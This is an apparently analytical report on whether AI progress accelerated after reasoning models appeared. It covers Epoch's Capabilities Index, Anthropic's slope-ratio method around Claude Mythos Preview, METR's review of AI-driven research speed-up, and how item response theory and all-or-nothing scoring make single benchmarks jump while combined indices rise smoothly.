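| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 64% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 57% |

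Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most useful row, because Anthropic let users switch its long reasoning on and off. Its lowest score, 66%, presumably comes from a run with reasoning off. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 11 points over its predecessor from training and another 11 to 14 from thinking for longer. Epoch AI found a similar split across several tests by converting scores into the extra training compute that would have produced them. It attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Epoch considers plausible but can't confirm.

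More computation at answer time is not enough on its own. Voting among 64 attempts at each AIME question closed only 4 points of the 65-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. This may understate what GPT-4o could do, because voting among short answers isn't the same as one long chain of thought. ARC Prize makes the stronger claim that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to o3's score. Extra computation helps a lot once a model has been trained to reason. The released version of o3 gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 between its low and medium settings.

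The Gemini row shows that reasoning training doesn't guarantee a gain, although the ordinary version came out two weeks after the experimental Thinking one and had other improvements. The Llama row shows that some of the ability passes from one model to another. Llama, which another company made, gained 9 points after DeepSeek trained it on reasoning that R1 had written.

That kind of transfer also weakens the case for better data as a separate cause. Models that answer without long reasoning kept improving, with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scoring 67% and 68% on GPQA Diamond. Something other than thinking time must have produced those gains. But Epoch notes that DeepSeek had trained even the first V3 partly on the output of an early reasoning model, so from late 2024, models that answer without long reasoning may still have learned from models that use it.

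The strongest evidence that reasoning was not the whole cause comes from models released before o1. Several models without long reasoning, notably Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, already lie on the faster trend in METR's time horizons. Anthropic may already have been using reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which a computer can check as easily as mathematics, or the gains may have come from better data. It is also possible that progress had not yet sped up, because a model that only made up for the stall in horizons after GPT-4 would look like the start of a faster trend. Neither the models of early 2024 nor a fit that allows only one date for the change is enough to determine which explanation is right.

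Heavier spending on training explains the least of the gains. Epoch estimates that the reasoning models it studied probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. GPT-4.5 probably took much more compute than the early reasoning models and still scored 7 or 8 points below o1 on GPQA Diamond. *METR Time Horizons* reports that training compute had long grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons, and that time horizons then began to grow faster without a matching rise in the growth of compute costs.

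Companies could move money towards reinforcement learning, which had taken a small share of the budget. Spending on a small item can grow tenfold without much effect on the total, but not for long. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that the old pace would return in 2026 or 2027. It noted that the same would follow if Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, is right that computation at answer time was the main cause of the faster growth. In METR's November 2026 update, horizons were still growing at about the faster rate. That counts against a short-lived boost, though the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

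The evidence suggests that a combination of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused the break on mathematics and science tests. The speed-up in time horizons may have begun earlier, and its cause is still unclear.

### Step, slope or both

| Test | Step | Faster slope |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Yes, from 9% to 45% with o1-preview and 74% with o1 | Can't tell, because o3 reached 97% by December |
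| GPQA Diamond | Yes, worth about six months | No sign of one, but scores were near the ceiling |
| FrontierMath | Yes, but small, from 2% to 9% | Yes, though there was no measurable earlier pace |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Yes, at least two, with the largest at a setting never sold | Can't tell |
| SimpleBench | Yes, but a model without reasoning matched it | Not from reasoning alone |
| MMLU | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 at launch | No | Too new to have a slope |

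Most of the individual tests could show a step change in scores but not a lasting change in the rate of progress, because scores started too close to zero or neared the maximum soon after the reasoning models arrived. FrontierMath is the only test here whose scores stayed between these extremes for most of a year, and they kept rising. The evidence for faster progress after 2024 therefore comes mainly from measures that combine many tests. Any test chosen because it was hard for GPT-4o and easy to grade was likely to show a step change.

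## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump or a point on the line?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to partners who would use it to secure their software. The case that it was a jump comes mainly from Anthropic, which measured it on its own index and found it well above the trend line through the company's earlier models. Epoch AI's September table has no ECI score for it, but outside estimates of that score are close to the trend line for the whole industry.

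### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic introduced an index called the Anthropic ECI (AECI) in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and the company uses the slope of the index to watch for that.

Anthropic applies Epoch's statistical method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own internal ones. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and internal data, so the two are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with ECI scores.

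To look for acceleration, Anthropic calculates a slope ratio:

1. Take each Anthropic model's best score across its thinking and effort settings.
2. Drop every model that did not raise the company's record.
3. Choose one of the remaining models as the breakpoint, and fit one line to the period before it and another to the period after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed. Anthropic repeats the calculation with the break at each of the three models before the newest, and the table shows the lowest and highest results.

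| Break placed at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

### Why the ratio is so unstable

When the break is at Opus 4.6, the later period contains only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, announced 61 days apart. That is a sixth of a year, so a one-point error in the gap between their scores changes the later slope by six points a year and the ratio by nearly 0.4. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 adds a third model and lengthens the period to 134 days, which roughly halves the effect of a one-point error.

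Mythos Preview's score could plausibly be off by several points. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy to measure the model precisely, and Anthropic calls the error bars on the score "quite large". It considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, because a different but equally reasonable set could raise or lower the score.

The ratio also can't distinguish a step change from a slope change when the newest model is the one that stands out. If the old pace never changed and the newest model simply landed some points above the line, the result would be

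> slope ratio = 1 + step ÷ (old slope × years since the breakpoint)

With a step of 5.8 points and an old slope of 13.6 points a year, the ratio is 3.6 if the breakpoint was 61 days ago, 2.2 if it was 134 days ago and 1.4 if it was a year ago. The same step can therefore look like a modest or a large acceleration, depending on when the company released its earlier models.

Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It concluded that the trend had steepened, but by an amount that varied significantly with the data and method. It did not claim to know whether the faster pace would last.

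### Opus 4.7 and the models after it

The step and slope in that example come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the usual scatter. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

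Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and the calculation uses only models that set a record. This rule is a weakness because it discards later models that could show a record to be an outlier. Excluding Opus 4.7 mattered little, since it belongs to a smaller and cheaper class of model and was not meant to beat Mythos Preview.

A better comparison comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which describes an internal system, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress, and Anthropic saw no jump like the one in April from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The blogger suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic built it for its own use and may not have trained it in general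 skills.

### Mythos Preview on other people's tests

METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 130 days, roughly the rate METR has measured since 2023, 12 hours would grow to 16.6 hours in the 61 days between the two models. At the faster rate since 2024, doubling every 89 days, it would grow to 19.3 hours. A lower bound of 16 hours is consistent with both rates and with a much larger jump, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

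In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated the horizon from the AECI instead, because the two measures had moved together for earlier models. The estimate was about 40 hours, which would be more than a threefold rise in two months. METR could not have confirmed it, because the longest task in its suite took about 30 hours.

The clearest outside evidence of a jump is in computer security. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, placed Mythos Preview above both trends it had fitted to its results on cyber tasks. Anthropic also called the model a step change in finding software vulnerabilities.

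There is a smaller result on research skills. One of Anthropic's outside partners gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to discover. The model found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to reach the same insights, but noted that the task was unusually easy to check.

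### The same scores on the industry's line

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale so that he could compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. The result was about 161, within Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that week of about 157 to 164. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 159.5 on the day of the announcement, so the model was about 1.5 points ahead, or less than six weeks of progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI progress, also judged Mythos Preview to be near the trend.

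The estimate is probably a little high. Todd reports that Anthropic set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, whereas Epoch uses the original June version. The October version scores 134.3 on Epoch's scale, so if GPT-5 is at 150 on both scales, 20 points on Anthropic's scale equal 15.7 on Epoch's. Correcting fully for this lowers a score of 161 to 158.6, about a point below the line. Naam may already have made part of the correction, in which case the right figure is between 158.6 and 161.

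The two charts use the same Anthropic data, as a commenter on Todd's article points out, but they compare the model with different things. Anthropic's line runs through its own models, which had trailed the frontier for most of 2025. The table below compares some of Anthropic's models with the line Epoch AI fitted to record-setting reasoning models from all companies.

| Model | Release | ECI | Epoch's line | Difference |
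|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 143.7 | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 150.0 | −5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 158.6 to 161 (estimate) | 159.5 | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
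| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

Anthropic was nearly five months behind the line in August 2025 and about two months behind in February 2026. Mythos Preview brought it roughly level, so the model could be a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the frontier. Any lead was also short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on 23 April.

### Did the frontier stay on the line?

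Four models set the ECI record between January and June 2026, and all were close to Epoch's line. GPT-5.3 Codex was 0.9 points below it, and GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were 0.3, 1.6 and 0.5 points above. This only mildly supports a steady trend, since Epoch used those same models to fit the line.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out on 3 September, is a fairer test because Epoch had drawn the trend line before the model came out. The projection for that day was 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. The model scored 167, which is about six weeks ahead of the line and well inside the interval. During the summer, two large models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each scored about two points below the line.

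The exception is Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 and leads the industry by about as much as Mythos Preview led Anthropic's earlier models. Epoch changed its statistical method in November, which may account for some of Fable 5.2's lead.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

If Mythos Preview started a faster trend, Anthropic's later models should rise further and further above the old one. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated its speed-up at no less than 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the later one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

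METR checked this by working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its report on 5 November. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October.

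METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The speed-up on the AECI was 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is close to the lowest ratio Anthropic published in April and less than half the highest.

A single step at Mythos Preview accounts for part of this. In a year at the old pace the index would gain 13.6 points, and the 5.8-point step raises that to 19.4, or 1.4 times as much. A fitted line can show up to about 1.6 times the old pace, because a step in the middle of a period steepens it. Both figures are below METR's central estimate, so the models after Mythos Preview must also have improved faster than the old pace, though METR's interval is too wide to rule out the step alone as the explanation.

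METR's reservations are substantial:

- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.
- The estimate could also be too low, if automating more research tasks speeds progress up further.
- Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

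Infobae reports that METR itself thinks the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

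### What lifted the score?

Part of the answer is that Anthropic had been improving slowly. Its best ECI score rose only 2.6 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. A company that falls behind can gain quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, and its own scores will then accelerate even if the frontier moves at a constant speed. Todd thinks one of the two most plausible explanations is that the gain was a fluke or Anthropic catching up.

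Anthropic's choice of tests probably matters less than it first appears. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long, multi-step tasks, while mathematics drives the top scores on Epoch's. But the speed-up also appears on Epoch's index. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's best ECI score rose about 13 points a year. From there to Claude Fable 5 it rose about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. Private benchmarks can't have produced that increase, although ending the calculation on a record-setting model somewhat overstates it.

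Todd's other leading explanation is a larger training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months, so it would produce a step without a lasting change in pace. Opus 4.7 fits this account well, because Anthropic released it in the same month as Mythos Preview, yet it gained almost nothing on the old trend line. That is hard to explain if better research methods had been improving all of the company's models, though Opus 4.7's training may have started too early to benefit from them.

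METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration since October 2025. That makes compute a poor explanation for the year as a whole, but a larger run could still have caused the April step, because a company whose total compute grows steadily can put an unusual share of it into one model.

The remaining possibility is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. In April Anthropic gave four reasons for rejecting this:

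- The people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview said in interviews that they had no significant help from AI. Anthropic could not publish the details.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave. Mythos Preview itself could only affect its successors.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less.
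- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries on its own turned out to be overstated. In some cases it had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written.

The third reason can be quantified by supposing that the speed of progress is the researchers' output raised to some power α. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take an increase in output roughly ten times larger than the fourfold increase its staff reported. That implies an α of about 0.19, so a fourfold increase in output would speed up progress about 1.3 times. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that the true increase in output was only about 1.6-fold. He calculates that this would speed up progress 1.2 times, which implies a higher α of about 0.39.

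The relevant help in developing Mythos Preview came from earlier models. Anthropic's researchers said in February that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, which would give a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.3 times, depending on the exponent. Even if they were right about their productivity, that speed-up is far too small to produce a ratio of 1.86, let alone 4.28.

Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it criticised the staff survey's size, wording and answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model were reporting about a twelvefold gain, which METR also treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on code instead of a survey. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight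 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled the researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

METR's November findings are compatible with Anthropic's April account because METR found that AI's contribution to the acceleration was growing. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain about that figure. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when Anthropic was developing the advances that led to Mythos Preview. Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, concluded from the report that Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview did not reach.

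## How can single tests jump while a combined index rises smoothly?

Claude Mythos Preview was above the UK AI Security Institute's trends on computer-security tasks but close to the industry's trend line on the ECI. Both results can be right. A model's score on a single test follows an S-shaped curve. It can stay near zero for years and then climb to almost 100% within months, even if the underlying ability grows at a constant rate. The ECI uses many such curves to infer a single estimate of ability.

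### From ability to score

The ECI uses the same school-testing formula as Epoch AI's indices for mathematics and WeirdML V2. The formula comes from a field called item response theory:

> expected score = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, *b* is difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once, without using release dates or training compute. A smooth trend over time therefore comes from the scores rather than from an assumption in the method.

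Many AI benchmarks publish only overall scores, so the ECI treats each benchmark as a single long question. Ho and colleagues justify the S-shaped curve by reasoning that a model's score rises in proportion to its ability, except on tests that are far too hard or far too easy, where it stays at 0% or 100%. Rounding off the corners of that line gives an S.

How steeply a test's score rises depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can answer most of them, so the score rises quickly over a short range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, describes the trade-off for test designers. Questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive within a narrow range of ability. Varied questions cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

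Epoch AI illustrates the effect with two tests of the same difficulty, 145.4. The last row of the table uses the rate from Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, 14.2 points a year.

| | WeirdML (*a* = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (*a* = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
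| Time needed at 14.2 points a year | about 2½ years | about 11 months |

### Three tests and one steady climb

Suppose θ rises by 10 points every year, and three tests have difficulties of 130, 145 and 160 and a steepness of 0.3.

| Year | θ | Test A (*b* = 130) | Test B (*b* = 145) | Test C (*b* = 160) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 125 | 18% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
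| 1 | 130 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 135 | 82% | 5% | 0% | 29% |
| 2 | 140 | 95% | 18% | 0% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 145 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 150 | 100% | 82% | 5% | 62% |
| 3.5 | 155 | 100% | 95% | 18% | 71% |
| 4 | 160 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% |
| 4.5 | 165 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 170 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

Someone who followed only test B would see almost no progress for a year and a half, a rise from 5% to 82% over the next year and a half, and then a plateau. Each test in turn gains 32 percentage points in a single half-year, but the average of the three never gains more than about 12, because one test starts rising quickly as another levels off.

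Test C also shows why such jumps are hard to forecast. Its scores round to zero for the first two years, and those zeros don't indicate when scores will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since few models have done well on them yet.

The index reverses the calculation. A score of 82% on test B means odds of about 4.5 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.5, and dividing by the steepness of 0.3 gives 5, so the model is 5 points above the test's difficulty, at 150. Test A is nearly useless for this model because its expected score there is 99.8%, and losing half a percentage point would lower the estimate from that test by about four points.

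Epoch's assumptions about noise imply that, if tests are otherwise equally noisy, a test's weight in a model's estimate is roughly proportional to *a*² × *p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the test's steepness and *p* is the model's expected score. A test on which the model scores 99% has about a twenty-fifth of the weight it would have at 50%. At equal scores, a test as steep as ARC-AGI has about seven times the weight of one as shallow as WeirdML.

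Steps in the record add to the effect. The release of o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points. If a test's difficulty lies midway between the old and new records, a rise of that size takes the score from 33% to 67% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, but only from 43% to 57% on one as steep as WeirdML. If the difficulty lies 30 points above the old record, the score on the ARC-AGI-like test stays below 1%. A gain of a few points on the index can therefore come with a large jump on one test and almost no change on another, which is part of the background to o3's leap on ARC-AGI-1.

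### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath and consists of research-level math problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected set. It later solved the last one, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Over those 14 months the best ECI score rose from 147.5 to 167, or about 17 points a year, which is only a little above the trend. A logistic curve through the two Tier 4 scores would need a steepness of about 0.34, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI. That steepness is plausible for a set of problems that are all extremely hard, though two points aren't enough to tell whether the scores in between followed such a curve. The June 2026 corrections to the problems probably helped too.

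Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI agent has to work out without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

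On the logistic scale, the intermediate scores make this jump look like a fast climb in several stages. A score's log-odds, the natural logarithm of its odds, rises linearly with θ if the model behind the ECI is right. The four scores have log-odds of −5.3, −2.5, −0.8 and 0.5. The last two gains are the largest in percentage points, at 22 and 33, but the smallest in log-odds, where the rise from 0.5% to 7.8% is the largest.

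The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what the model has learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 in the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

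According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixes the two harnesses.

OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that two harness changes, retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations, let GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give about 23%, so a score in the twenties might be a fairer comparison for Astra's 99.9%, although OpenAI may have used different games from those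 behind the 7.8%.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra a "meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". Its gain on ARC-AGI-3 is large in either harness. But on the ECI, Astra was about six weeks ahead of Epoch's trend line, so one test isn't enough to support the wider claim about frontier performance.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers had debated sudden gains before, mostly by comparing models of different sizes. In January 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that more of the same ingredient can produce a new kind of behaviour. One of his examples was uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but starts a nuclear reaction when the amount is large and dense enough.

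Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, accuracy stayed close to zero until models reached 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family and 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family, then rose sharply.

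Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produces most such jumps. Suppose an answer takes several steps and earns a point only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the chance of earning the point is the product of the chances of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting each step right | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
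|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0% |
| 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 70% | 17% | 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

As a model's success rate on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80%, its success rate on a task that requires 20 correct steps rises only from almost 0% to about 1%. Raising the per-step rate from 80% to 99% then takes the task's success rate from 1% to 82%.

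Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation in three ways:

- They gave models from the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Accuracy jumped with model size. When they instead counted how many changes would turn the model's answer into the correct one, the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of questions, even the small models turned out to be right more often than chance.
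- They looked at where others had reported emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, an exact match with the right answer or a point for ranking the right option first. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probabilities it gave to the options, the jumps disappeared.
- They created jumps on purpose in image models, which nobody had described as having emergent abilities. One way was to count a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a fixed limit.

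This is strong evidence that scoring rules can create jumps, but it is less clear that it rules out emergence. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and had shown that models got better at predicting the right text at sizes where their scores had not yet risen. But the smooth measure didn't predict the size at which the scores would jump. In a later reply, Jason Wei, the lead author, argued that people want the exact answer for many tasks, and that a nearly correct sum is still wrong.

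Later work has supported parts of both positions. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models, far more than the handful of sizes in earlier studies, and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves predictable from weaker models. Du and colleagues (2024) found abilities that stayed at chance until a model's training error fell below a threshold, even on continuous scores. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice results remain hard to predict from scale, because accuracy depends on the probability the model gives each wrong option as well as the right one.

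Among frontier benchmarks, the reply of Schaeffer and colleagues applies best to tests such as AIME and FrontierMath, which check only the final answer to a long argument. On these tests, a modest gain in reliability at each step could account for much of a sudden rise in scores. The number of problems that a user could hand over to the model would still rise suddenly.

### Why a crowded record looks smooth

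Model builders also smooth the record. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, was a major advance in training neural networks. It let them match an earlier image model with one-fourteenth as many training steps, but their paper lowered the best error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

One explanation on AI forums is that researchers work on a system until it beats the record and then publish. A large improvement in method therefore first appears as a small gain, and competitors achieve the rest over the following months. Large gains can still appear at once, though. Residual networks, another new design, cut the error to 3.57% later the same year.

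Pooling many tests smooths the index in a second way, because jumps on different tests come at different times and each one moves the combined figure only a little. Test designers also replace tests that every model passes with new ones just beyond the reach of current models, so at any time some tests are in the steep middle of their curves.

A common objection is that general AI could still arrive in a sudden last step. Records rise gradually when many researchers compete on a known measure and small gains are rewarded. But a single discovery might add an ability that no current test measures, or one company might keep its intermediate results to itself. The usual answer is that AI already attracts enormous investment, so many people would be looking for small gains on whatever measure mattered most. Those incentives make a gradual approach more likely, but the smoothness of past records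 can't prove that the last step will be gradual.

### What one number can hide

If a model's ability rises by 20 points on two of 20 equally weighted tests and stays the same on the other 18, its index rises by only about 2 points. That is less than two months of progress at the recent pace, even though the change could be dramatic for people who do the kind of work those two tests cover.

Computer security is the clearest case. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and computer security, and many of the benchmarks in the security index are not in the general ECI. A leap in hacking ability like the one the UK AI Security Institute measured for Mythos Preview could therefore leave the general ECI almost unchanged. Epoch AI also notes in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

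Ho and colleagues checked how well a single number predicts the scores on each test. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. The prediction errors were systematic. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that most of the variation was explained by general ability and a second factor he called "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

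*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, mainly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The problem is milder when comparing only language models, which mostly improve on the same tests together.

### Are the units real?

According to Epoch AI, the ECI scale is linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but other things people care about need not rise linearly with it. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

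The equation guarantees only that, on any one test, equal gains in ECI multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML. The scores don't show that multiplying the odds by the same factor always represents the same gain in ability.

The choice of curve also affects how much ability a gain in score represents. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. On the S-curve, moving from 90% to 99% on a test takes slightly more ability than moving from 50% to 90%, while on the straight line it takes less than a quarter as much. Pooling tests reduces the difference, because most models have middling scores on some other test, but scores alone don't determine the size of a unit of ability.

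If each test's curve could have its own shape, the θ scale could be stretched or squeezed without changing any predicted score. Such rescaling would preserve the order of the models and any step large enough to stand out from its neighbours on every reasonable scale. It could much more easily change how the slopes of distant periods compare.

The choice of tests affects the index's pace only modestly. When Ho and colleagues fitted the index to 100 random selections of their benchmarks, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, with a range of 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. However, random selections keep the mix of subjects about the same, so they can't reveal a bias in that mix. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight without changing any questions or answers.

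Many newer tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. If the ECI came to depend more on these skills just as companies began to train for them in 2024, part of its acceleration could reflect a change in what it measures.

### Did the common structure shift?

Krakauer (2026) looked for a change of this kind in scores from 39 models and 14 benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If models that do well on one test do well on all of them, a single mix accounts for nearly all of that variation. The table shows the share it accounts for on four tests: MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

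| Period | Models | Share of variation from the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

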